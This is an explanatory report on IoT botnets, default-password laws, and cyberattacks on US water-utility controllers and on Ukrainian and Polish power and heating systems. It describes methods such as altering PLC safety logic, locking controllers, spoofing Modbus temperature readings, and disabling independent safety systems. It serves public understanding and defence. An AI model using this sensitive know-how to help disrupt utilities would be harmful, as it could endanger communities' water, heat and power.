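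The 2025 record attack was about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs, but the number of devices grew by less than that. Each device would have sent about 2.5 megabits per second if 250,000 had produced the attack on Krebs, compared with about 10 if three million produced the 2025 record. Faster home connections probably explain part of the increase per device.

Kimwolf is a botnet of Android devices, mostly cheap boxes for streaming television. The security firm Synthient, in *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, calls it a variant of Aisuru and estimates that it had more than two million devices, which used about 12 million IP addresses a week. The Chinese firm XLab separately estimated at least 1.8 million devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the blog that Mirai had attacked, concluded from XLab's work that different groups ran Aisuru and Kimwolf, and that the blog had probably mistaken some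 of Kimwolf's early attacks for Aisuru's.

Kimwolf matters here mainly because it spread to devices that internet scans normally can't detect. A home router usually refuses connections that start from outside, which hides the television box behind it. Kimwolf's operators got in through residential proxy services, which rent out people's home connections so that customers' traffic appears to come from those homes. The proxy software often arrives hidden in a phone app or already installed on a television box.

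The proxy companies were supposed to stop customers from contacting other devices inside the home. Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, found that Kimwolf's operators had got around those checks at IPIDEA, the largest such service. They then looked for Android devices that the manufacturer had shipped with a factory diagnostic mode switched on. That mode gave anyone on the local network full control without a password. KrebsOnSecurity describes how a house guest whose phone has a proxy app could leave the host's television box and photo frame infected.

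In Synthient's scans of IPIDEA's network, 67% of the Android devices accepted connections without a password, and about six million addresses were vulnerable. Synthient sells data on proxy networks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But Spur, a tracking firm in the same business, tested the findings and confirmed that IPIDEA had allowed unfiltered access to home networks. IPIDEA blamed an old testing module and fixed the fault in late December 2025.

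A home's smart lock, heating controls and plugs may sit behind the same router as the television box. Any of them that trusts the local network could be open to an intruder who gets in through the box. Neither Synthient nor KrebsOnSecurity reports that Kimwolf accessed such a device, but a device hidden from scans can still be reachable from a compromised one on the same network.

### Takedowns

Authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets on 19 March 2026. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). According to court documents, Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf,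 KrebsOnSecurity reported.

It's hard to tell how much this helped. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 935 attacks above one terabit per second in the first half of the year, 130 in the first quarter and 805 in the second, after the takedown. In its next report, Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 for the third quarter and suggested that the police action might explain the fall. The earlier sixfold rise makes that explanation less convincing. Attackers also changed methods during these months, so counts of large attacks are a poor guide to the number of infected devices.

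A takedown usually seizes the servers that send commands and leaves the devices as vulnerable as before. After one earlier takedown, Brundage watched Kimwolf grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. IPIDEA's fix probably did Kimwolf more lasting damage because it closed Kimwolf's way into the devices, but similar networks remain. In November 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Google and its partners had dismantled another botnet, made up of 1.3 million television boxes that came with proxy software preinstalled.

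Mirai's own code is also still in use. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes Evooo1Bot, a botnet built on that code that uses devices to relay other people's traffic. A post by the security firm Fortinet, republished by ASCII.jp as *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), lists ten known flaws that the botnet tries to exploit. Nine affect office phone systems, routers and similar equipment, and the tenth affects an industrial remote terminal unit, a small computer that passes readings and commands between equipment in the field and a control centre.

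Evooo1Bot's operators appear to want that unit to carry traffic, just as they use routers. But malware that can run commands on the unit may be only a few steps from controlling the equipment it switches, and the utility that owns the unit can't safely assume that the intruder will never look for that equipment.

### Laws against default passwords

The United Kingdom has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since 29 April 2024, under its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. Each unit must have its own password, or the owner must set one. Manufacturers must also tell people how to report security flaws and how long each device will receive updates, though the law sets no minimum period.

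This rule targets the weakness that Mirai first used, since a list of 62 passwords is useless if every camera has a different one. But the rule would not have stopped the version that doubled the botnet in November 2016, which exploited a software flaw. It is also unclear whether a ban on shared passwords covers Kimwolf's television boxes, where the diagnostic mode required no password.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, including industrial controllers. Products must have secure default settings, and manufacturers must normally fix flaws for at least five years. The law entered into force in December 2024, but its requirements apply in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The main security requirements apply from 11 December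 2027, and only to products that reach the market or are substantially modified after that date.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the British law has reduced the number of vulnerable devices, but it would work slowly even if every new device complied. If households replace their cameras and routers every seven years, at a steady rate, they would have replaced about 37% of the old devices by December 2026, 2.6 years after the ban began. If devices last ten years, the figure is 26%. In the EU, half of the old devices would still be in use in mid-2031 with a seven-year life, or at the end of 2032 with a ten-year life. Industrial equipment would take longer still to replace, and much of it would outlive a five-year promise of updates.

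Old flaws are still worth trying, and Evooo1Bot's list includes one from 2007. FlyLegit, a botnet that spreads through weak passwords and a 2018 router flaw, had about 2,000 active devices in mainland China in September 2026, according to IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026). That is less than 1% of Mirai's usual size. The difference may be because fewer devices have open logins than in 2016, or because rival botnets already hold most of those that do.

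Most of the devices are also outside the countries where the British and European laws apply. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of Mirai's infections at the time of the attack on Krebs, and neither the United Kingdom nor any EU country was among the ten worst affected. Large manufacturers may prefer to sell one secure version worldwide, which would protect devices in other countries too. This could have helped against Mirai, because a handful of well-known firms, including Dahua, Huawei and ZTE, made many of the devices that the researchers could identify. It would help less against Kimwolf, which infects television boxes from a changing collection of obscure brands. Regulators would probably have more success with the online shops that sell those boxes.

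Network operators can reduce infections much faster than product laws can. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of Mirai-infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell from about 39,000 to under 600. That network and two others accounted for 30% of the declines that Antonakakis and colleagues measured across networks. They infer that the operators probably intervened, though they don't know how. Deutsche Telekom, which could update its customers' routers remotely, patched them soon after the November attack. Attackers had reached those routers through the same remote-management system.

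## The 2023 to 2026 attacks on water-utility controllers in the United States

Attackers broke into controllers at US water utilities in November 2023, starting in March 2026, and again in late July 2026, using different methods each time. They took over far fewer devices than Mirai's operators, who controlled hundreds of thousands but showed little interest in using them to move anything. Some of the attackers at the water utilities stopped pumps. US agencies attribute the 2023 and March 2026 attacks to groups affiliated with Iran but haven't publicly said who carried out the July attacks.

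### Defaced screens in 2023

On 25 November 2023, attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water line from the treatment plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Secureworks' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* describes the attack as part of a global and probably opportunistic campaign. The attackers, who called themselves CyberAv3ngers, chose victims by brand of equipment, and Aliquippa used PLCs from the Israeli firm Unitronics. According to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, the attackers left a message calling all Israeli-made equipment a "legal target".

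The Unitronics PLCs accepted connections from the public internet and still had their default passwords, according to the government advisory *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023). The attackers got in through this weakness, which Mirai had used first.

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (AA26-097A, 2026), a later advisory by the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies, puts the damage at 75 devices or more and explains that the attackers also replaced the controllers' programs with their own. Someone who overwrites a whole program doesn't need to understand the plant, because almost any replacement stops the controller from doing its job. The agencies were still finding the malicious code in 2026, more than two years later. Presumably some owners never noticed it or had stopped relying on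 the controller.

The agencies attribute the campaign to people affiliated with the cyber command of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The group's claims are weak evidence because it had earlier claimed break-ins at Israeli infrastructure that never happened.

### Altered programs from March 2026

War between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026. The seven agencies say that a group of Iranian-affiliated hackers has disrupted PLCs at local governments, water utilities and energy companies since at least March. Their advisory, published on 7 April, covered Rockwell Automation controllers. On 22 July they extended it to include controllers from Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly other makers.

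These hackers worked more carefully than the 2023 attackers. They rented servers and ran the same manufacturers' programming software that plant engineers use. They connected to exposed PLCs and copied the project files, which contain the controllers' programs. Then they changed or deleted parts of the programs and altered the readings on staff's operator screens.

Copying the project file makes the fourth step, the process-linked write, much easier for an outsider, because the program shows which values in the controller's memory start the pump and which set off the alarm.

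At one site, the FBI found that the hackers had kept the ordinary control logic but added instructions that overrode those that keep the process within safe limits. On a town's water tank, for example, hackers might leave the pump starting at two metres and stopping at four, but disable the high-level alarm and the emergency stop. The tank would seem normal until a sensor failed or someone raised the set point. The agencies warn that such changes let equipment enter unsafe conditions without alerting staff.

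The agencies describe changes inside the PLC's own program, though some news coverage makes this sound like an attack on separate safety systems. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, writes that the group has shifted to "sabotaging computers used for safety processes". Changes to the PLC's program would not have stopped a float switch wired directly to the pump motor from cutting the power, at any site that had one.

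The agencies say the activity caused operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but they name no victims and describe no physical damage. The attackers showed more skill in this episode than in the others, yet it has the fewest documented effects. It isn't clear whether the altered programs did little harm or the victims haven't made the harm public.

On 30 November, the security firm Palo Alto Networks, working with Siemens, published the most detailed investigation since then, Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). It identifies the hackers as CyberAv3ngers, whereas the seven agencies had noted only that CyberAv3ngers had carried out similar activity before. It also lists targets in the United Kingdom. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises the findings on how the group prepared.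 The group spent 18 months building and rotating a network of more than 65 rented servers, some of them leased over two years before the government's warning. It needed no custom malware, and its traffic could resemble authorised engineering work.

The US and UK intrusions that Geller presents as a new campaign are more likely an old one that researchers have newly documented, given the age of the servers. The investigation also adds less independent support than it may seem to for the claim that safety logic was sabotaged, because Unit 42 was citing CISA on that point, according to IntelFusions.

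### The lockouts of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* later put the number of states at a dozen or more.

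This time the attackers connected to exposed Rockwell MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 PLCs, set new passwords and changed the controllers' network addresses. A utility's operator screens could no longer connect to the PLC, and staff who found it couldn't log in. The attackers mostly left the controllers' programs unchanged, but at least one organisation discovered altered programs at several of its sites.

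An attacker can lock a PLC without knowing what equipment it controls, but then can't choose the physical effect. The FBI and EPA report both flooding and loss of pressure. They haven't published the sequence of events at any site, but a single lockout could plausibly cause either. Suppose the PLC at a water tank sends level readings to a second PLC, which runs a pump a mile away. If the attacker changes the first PLC's address, the readings stop arriving. The tank may then overfill if the pump is programmed to keep running without them, or will drain if the pump is programmed to stop.

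The best-documented victim is Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people. Early on the Monday, staff found that the pump at the treatment plant wasn't working. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, report that the attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the plant. The city drew water from its tower and asked residents to use less. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, the mayor said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports instead that workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. Both could be true if staff ran the pump by hand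 while they repaired the controls. The city reported no problem with water quality.

Other places had very different experiences, as McLaughlin and the security firms LevelBlue and Cyware describe:

| Place | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Lost cellular links to two water towers and several sewage lift stations; crews kept service normal by hand | LevelBlue |
| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Trouble with automated controls; water stayed safe and available | LevelBlue |
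| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Brief state of emergency | McLaughlin |
| Clayton County, Georgia | Pump station failure at night, pressure drop, boil-water notice for about 300,000 customers | McLaughlin; Cyware |
| Michigan, nine systems | All kept operating safely | LevelBlue |
| Childersburg, Alabama | Confirmed attack, no disruption to service | Cyware |

The FBI and EPA say the severity depended on the PLC's model, its function, including whether it monitored or controlled equipment, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Braham and Plymouth show the effect of function. In Braham, the attack stopped the plant. Plymouth has almost 50 times as many people, but the affected PLCs there tracked water levels, pressure, pump operations and alarms. When they went offline, the city could no longer monitor its equipment, but crews could still run it.

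The agencies don't explain why the model mattered. One clue is that CISA (2026) referred owners of the 1400 to special instructions from Rockwell for regaining access when they don't know the password.

Clayton County had the largest reported effect, and an attacker can cause a similar one without interfering with water treatment. Pressure inside a pipe keeps groundwater from seeping in through cracks. When the pressure falls, the utility can't be sure the water is clean, so it tells customers to boil their water.

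### What "over 100" counts

In August, CISA said it had observed malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector during July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Greig (2026), in *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks*, describes this as "breaching more than 100 different entities". That goes further than CISA's wording, because CISA counted targeted systems rather than break-ins, and a single utility can own several exposed systems.

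Minnesota's count of more than 30 water systems is more reliable, because the state included a system only after investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology. But officials stressed that the count didn't mean every one of those communities had lost service.

The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, according to McLaughlin. Even if the 100 devices CISA counted each belonged to a different system, the July attackers targeted only about one system in 1,500, and a tiny share of the roughly 40,000 industrial devices that Censys finds exposed in the country. Still, Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't remember so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

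SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) understates the attacks. It reports CISA as saying that none caused significant disruption, and concludes that most were attempts at reconnaissance and access. But CISA's own alert of 30 July reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and locking staff out of a controller goes beyond reconnaissance.

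### One set-up, many customers

The attackers probably reused methods across the 30 water systems they got into in two days. The FBI and EPA found similar network set-ups, supplied by third parties, at several victims, and warned that this similarity could let attackers repeat a successful attack on other systems. Small utilities often hire a contractor to install their controls, and the contractor has good reason to install the same PLC and modem, with the same settings, for each customer.

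When one contractor uses the same settings and password for many towns' controllers, an attacker who can get into one can get into all of them. Suppose 30 towns have exposed controllers and the attacker has an even chance of getting into each one. If the set-ups are unrelated, the attacker will probably get into between 10 and 20. If they are identical, the attacker gets into all 30 or none. The average is 15 in both cases, but with identical set-ups the attacker only has to work out how to get into one site, and can move on to another contractor's customers if that fails.

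Nobody has publicly shown that this happened in Minnesota. State officials noted similarities in timing and technology but named no controller family or method of access (The Hacker News, 2026). Either a shared contractor or a simple search for one model of PLC would fit the facts.

Cellular modems made the attacks easier to repeat. CISA says attackers commonly reached PLCs that were connected directly to a modem, and Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, adds that many had no firewall or gateway in between. Utilities may have no record of these modems, and CISA urged even utilities with mature security programmes to check for them.

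That may partly explain why official warnings had so little effect. The agencies had urged owners in April to take PLCs off the public internet, and repeated the advice on 22 July, four days before the Minnesota attacks. A town could have read both warnings and sincerely believed that they didn't apply. The contractor who installed the modems is better placed to act, and could fix the same problem for dozens of customers at once. CISA's guidance of 21 August is meant to help utilities find such equipment themselves.

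### Why the harm stayed local

Towns mostly have separate water systems. Braham's failed pump couldn't lower the pressure in Plymouth, because the two cities don't share pipes. To cut off 30 towns, an attacker has to succeed 30 times, even if a shared set-up makes each repetition easy. A local failure can still affect many people if they depend on one pump station, as 300,000 customers did in Clayton County.

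Stored water also gives staff time to respond. If Braham's residents use 300 litres each per day, the city needs about 21,000 litres an hour, so a 90-minute outage would take about 32,000 litres from the tower. A tower holding 200,000 litres would last more than nine hours. An attacker would have to keep the plant offline for longer than that to make taps run dry, while staff tried to restart it.

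Operators can often run a water system without the controller, because changing the controller's password doesn't disable the hand switches. Five Minnesota cities switched to manual operation, according to Security Today's *Minnesota Water Facilities Shift to Manual Operations Following Cyberattacks* (2026).

A small town can run its water system manually for a morning, but sustaining manual operation is much harder because it takes so much staff time. If a utility has ten remote sites and each needs a half-hour visit, including the drive, every four hours, the visits take 30 hours of work a day. That is more than two people can do on 12-hour shifts, and Cavendish, Vermont, has only two water and wastewater operators. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation before they need it.

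Quick recovery also depends on a clean backup. Braham could restore its backup within 90 minutes. If attackers have altered a program without being noticed, the owner may already have backed up the altered version, so the FBI and EPA tell owners to check a backup before restoring it. They also tell owners to check the program on a PLC before turning its physical key switch, if it has one, to "Run", because that setting locks in whatever program is on the controller, including a malicious one.

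The attackers' aims probably limited the harm too. Alex Orleans, who leads threat intelligence at the email security firm Sublime Security, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran generally uses cyberattacks more for psychological effect than for destruction. If Iran was responsible in July, the lockout fits that description well, because it made national news but left the water safe.

Tanks and hand switches would give less protection against the methods of March 2026. A lockout is obvious, so staff go to the site and run the equipment by hand. If attackers only disable an alarm, staff have no reason to do so until something goes wrong. Poisoning a town's water remotely would probably still be difficult, as people in the industry told McLaughlin. Chris Hughes, one of the two operators in Cavendish, can imagine a hacker varying the pressure until a pipe bursts.

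### Who carried out the July attacks

The alerts that the FBI, EPA and CISA issued on 30 July did not name a culprit. Several US officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks but hadn't reached a definitive conclusion. Cyware describes an alert from the Minnesota Fusion Center, a state intelligence-sharing office, as the first known official document to blame Iranian-affiliated actors.

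Those who suspect Iran differ on which Iranian group was responsible. Joe Slowik of the intelligence company Dataminr attributes the attacks to the IRGC's cyber command, the body behind CyberAv3ngers. Researchers cited by Cyware consider Handala a plausible alternative. The US Justice Department says Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security operates Handala.

The case for blaming Iran rests mainly on the war and the earlier attacks, which LevelBlue calls consistent with the July attacks in technique and timing. The closest public link to the March campaign is the altered programs at one July victim. Other details fit less well. The agencies' 22 July list of PLC models did not include the MicroLogix series, and the July attackers mostly locked controllers instead of rewriting their programs. Nobody took credit, although CyberAv3ngers had advertised its work in 2023. Anyone can get into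 an exposed PLC that has a default password, so the method is weak evidence of who used it.

Developments since September have strengthened the general case against CyberAv3ngers more than the case that it carried out the July lockouts. In early September, the US State Department offered $10 million for information on Amir Yaryab, who it says leads the IRGC's cyber command and controls CyberAv3ngers. The accusation Greig quotes lists energy, shipping and finance among the targets, but not water. The methods Unit 42 documented, such as rewriting control logic with engineering software, match the March attacks better than the July lockouts. Geller nevertheless describes CyberAv3ngers as the group behind the earlier attacks on water utilities. As of early December 2026, Iran is the likeliest culprit for July, but no US agency appears to have published a formal finding.

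None of the reports on the 2023, March 2026 or July 2026 attacks says that the attackers used AI. Speaking generally, Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told SecureWorld that AI helps attackers find exposed equipment and write exploit code faster, but added that "the vulnerabilities were already there". Investigators have reported AI use elsewhere, including in an intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico, and to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers. Investigators might not be able to detect AI use in a lockout, because a changed password looks the same whether a person or an AI agent chose it. The July attackers had little need for AI, since a lockout takes hardly any skill. AI would have saved more work in the attacks that began in March, where someone had to read a site's program and work out which instructions kept it safe.

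## Attacks on electricity and heating in Ukraine and Poland

The attackers at US water utilities mostly found controllers on the public internet and used simple methods. Groups with more time and skill have attacked electricity and heating in Europe, and those attacks are better evidence of how much harm a serious effort can do. Investigators have published detailed accounts of four: the attacks on the Ukrainian grid in December 2015 and December 2016, on district heating in the Ukrainian city of Lviv in January 2024, and on Polish wind farms, solar farms and heat plants in December 2025. The longest outage lasted almost two days, and no customers in Poland lost supply.

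### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The fullest account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. It describes the outages as the first publicly acknowledged power cuts caused by a cyberattack.

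The intruders emailed Word and Excel attachments to office staff, who opened them and allowed them to run macros (small programs inside a document) that installed malware. The intruders then stole passwords and entered the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently required only a password. They had more than six months inside to prepare. They had to learn three control systems because each company used a different one.

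On the day of the attacks, the attackers locked operators out of their workstations and opened the breakers through the normal control software. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert based on interviews with the companies, the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 substations offline but think the true number is higher, which it must be, since one of the three companies alone reported 30.

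The attackers used malware to get in and to slow the recovery, but they opened the breakers themselves. They wiped computers and corrupted the firmware (built-in software) of the converters that carry commands to substations, so that staff couldn't close the breakers remotely. They also scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power in three hours at one company and up to six elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek. Two months later, ICS-CERT found that all three companies were still running under constraints.

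The second attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016. Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, reports that the attackers opened every circuit breaker in a transmission station north of Kyiv. The city lost an estimated one-fifth of its electricity consumption, according to Haji in *Industroyer*. ESET (2017), a Slovak security firm, reports that the blackout lasted about 75 minutes. The grid company switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018).

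This time a program, which ESET calls Industroyer and Dragos calls CRASHOVERRIDE, switched the breakers. It had modules for four protocols that substations use, and each module could open breakers at a preset time. Two hours later, another module deleted the files that staff would need to restore the control system.

Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, reconstructed the preparation from logs in *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018). The first phishing emails may date from January 2016, and the attackers were inside the office network by October at the latest. They reached the control network on 1 December. On 12 December they tried one administrator password on more than 100 machines, and within a week they had installed the malware. He found almost no custom software apart from the final modules, and concluded that the physical effect took specialised knowledge but the break-in required "no especially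 advanced set of skills".

The 2016 attackers automated what people had done by hand in 2015. The blackout was shorter, but they could reuse the program. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* describes the program as a framework for attacking grids in other countries too. It would need a new module for most North American utilities, which use a different protocol.

### False temperatures in Lviv

A district heating company heats water centrally and pipes it to apartment buildings, where controllers regulate the flow of heat. Late on 22 January 2024, in sub-zero weather, attackers interfered with the controllers of a company that heated more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), a Dragos report, describes the attack using information from Ukraine's security service.

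The attackers may have entered in April 2023 through a flaw in an internet-facing router. They collected passwords in November and December, and on the day of the attack they connected to IP addresses in Moscow. The company had not properly separated the router, its servers and the heating controllers, so the attackers could send Modbus commands straight to the controllers. Modbus doesn't check who sent a command.

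According to SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City’s Residents Without Heating*, the controllers began to register cold water as hot, and the heating stopped. Their programs may have been working as designed, but from a false temperature reading. The attackers also replaced the firmware with an older version that the company's monitoring didn't support, so staff could no longer see what the controllers were doing.

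Dragos believes the attackers used FrostyGoop, a small program that reads and changes values in Modbus devices. It could work on many kinds of equipment because it handles only the protocol. The user has to give it a target address, a memory location and a new value. Someone therefore had to find out which location in a Lviv heating controller affected the temperature reading, and what number would stop the heat.

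The accounts differ on how many people were affected. A spokesperson for Ukraine's security service told The Record that more than 600 "households" lost heating and hot water, and that the company restored service quickly. Graham and colleagues report that more than 600 apartment buildings were affected and that repairs took almost two days. About 100,000 people live in the district that local media named, according to The Record. If each building has 60 flats with 2.5 people in each, 600 buildings would house 90,000 people, which is close to the district's population, so the figure almost certainly refers to buildings.

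### Thirty energy sites and two heat plants in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers damaged controllers at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They also attacked a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, compares the attacks to arson.

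Each farm connects to the grid at an unstaffed substation. Every affected substation had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska says companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, which would explain how the attackers got into so many substations. Behind the firewalls, the attackers found devices that still had factory-set passwords. They uploaded corrupted firmware to some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the system files of others. They also reset communication devices and gave them new passwords and unreachable addresses, as attackers did at US water utilities seven months later.

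The grid operators lost the ability to monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating. The damaged controllers relayed commands to the substation and sent readings back, and the turbines and solar panels didn't need them from minute to minute. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but says Poland's grid would have remained stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

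At the large heat plant, intruders had been stealing information for months. CERT Polska found suspicious activity from March 2025, though it couldn't confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. In December the attackers tried to install a wiper, a program that destroys data, on computers across the plant's network, but security software on those computers blocked it.

A smaller heat plant, serving about 50,000 residents, fared worse, though the public didn't learn this until seven months later. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers switched several Siemens PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers didn't lose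 heat or electricity. Operators began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruder stayed in the network until after 10 a.m.

The attackers reached this plant by a new route, a private mobile data network that the regional grid operator ran, separate from the internet, to communicate with equipment at many sites. They got onto this network through a mobile router, from a wind farm they had already broken into. A misconfiguration let any device on the network contact any other. At the heat plant, one of these devices was a controller that still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's own control network. The attackers explored the plant's network for about a week and struck on 29 December, 11 days after they got in.

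CERT Polska checked past records and found that the heat plant's controller had not been visible on the public internet, so an estimate of reach based on counts of exposed devices would have missed it. Its surveys suggest that the same misconfiguration was common in Poland. A break-in at a Polish wind farm helped to stop a turbine at a heat plant on the same mobile network, whereas the attacker in Minnesota had to get into each town's system separately.

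Staff at the plant first blamed maintenance contractors and reported the turbine stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that morning. Without those attacks, the stoppage might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake. A few unexplained failures at other plants may well be unrecognised attacks.

### What the effort bought

| Attack | Known time inside beforehand | Who lost service | For how long | What ended the disruption |
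|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | More than six months | About 225,000 customers | Three to six hours | Manual operation |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | At least six weeks, perhaps 11 months | Part of the city | About 75 minutes | Manual operation |
| Lviv, January 2024 | Possibly nine months | Residents of over 600 apartment buildings | Almost two days | Repair of the heating controls |
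| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Three weeks at some sites | Nobody | No loss of supply | Generation never stopped |
| Large Polish heat plant, December 2025 | Probably months | Nobody | No loss of supply | Security software blocked the wiper |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, December 2025 | 11 days | Nobody | Short outage inside the plant | Backups |

The attackers had access for months and caused only hours or days of disruption, but they may not have spent all that time preparing it. The 2015 intrusions seem to have come from a broader campaign, and SANS and E-ISAC say it is unknown whether the attackers were already planning a blackout when they first got in. SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack's effect on the power system as low, though the three companies probably considered it critical.

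Measured in person-hours without service, the Lviv heating attack did the most harm, though it used the simplest method. Assuming 2.5 people per electricity customer, the 2015 blackout in Ukraine left people without electricity for a total of 1.7 million to 3.4 million person-hours. If 90,000 people in Lviv went without heating for 44 hours, the total is about 4 million. The Lviv figure is probably too high, since some buildings may have got their heat back before the repair was complete. But person-hours don't measure severity, and losing heating for two days in January is worse than losing electricity for an evening.

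Recovery time depended more on the type of failure than on the number of devices involved. When attackers open a breaker or stop a PLC, operators lose control temporarily, but the equipment still works once someone reaches it. Crews in Ukraine could close breakers by hand. The smaller Polish plant needed backups to recover, but it put the same PLCs back into use.

Corrupted firmware is harder to undo. SANS and E-ISAC describe the converters in Ukraine as unrecoverable, and losing them probably contributed to the months of constrained operation. In Poland, the attackers ruined the controller they had used to enter the smaller heat plant. A factory reset didn't restore it, and investigators had to prepare to unsolder its memory chip to look for evidence. Some of the farms' controllers could check that new firmware came from the manufacturer, but the owners hadn't turned that feature on, and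 a known flaw would have let attackers bypass it anyway. After the attack, US agencies warned that devices without such checks can be permanently damaged, according to Manufacturing Business Technology.

These were all small electronic devices, and a utility can keep spares in a storeroom. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to consider how many they would need. Large transformers and steam turbines are harder to replace because manufacturers usually build them to order, which can take a year or more. None of the investigators reports that an attacker damaged one.

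### What lasting damage took

Investigators discovered the program Stuxnet in 2010, after it had destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the speed of the motors that spin the centrifuges while staff saw normal readings on their screens. Its makers had to know how the plant had arranged its motors, which speeds would harm the centrifuges and what readings the staff expected. Stuxnet also spread to many computers elsewhere, but it was built to interfere only with controllers that matched its target, so it was harmless to the machinery of almost every other plant.

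The attacks in Ukraine and Poland required less knowledge of this kind, and their physical effects were correspondingly crude. In 2015 the operator screens showed which breaker was which, so anyone who knew that opening a breaker cuts the current could use them to cause a blackout. Stopping a PLC or ruining its firmware, like the lockouts at US water utilities, takes hardly any knowledge of the plant. The attackers at the Polish farms may have expected the damage to stop generation, which would mean they misunderstood what the controllers did.

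An intruder, whether a person or an AI agent, needs little knowledge of an industrial process to turn equipment off. Pushing a machine beyond what it can withstand takes much more knowledge, and the intruder usually also has to defeat the protective equipment designed to prevent this.

In a heat plant, for example, the main PLC might adjust a boiler's burner to keep steam pressure at 10 bar. A separate safety system, with its own pressure sensor and logic, closes the fuel valve at 12 bar, and a spring-loaded relief valve with no computer opens at 13 bar. An attacker who hijacks the PLC can run the burner at full power while showing staff a steady 10 bar. When the pressure reaches 12 bar, the safety system cuts the fuel and the plant stops. Residents may lose their heating, but the boiler is intact and staff can restart it once they have dealt with the PLC.

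The protection depends on the PLC and the safety system being independent. If the PLC fails dangerously once in ten years and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred, the two will fail together about once in 1,000 years. That estimate applies only to accidental failures. An attacker who can reach both systems from the same network can disable the safety system first and then attack the PLC.

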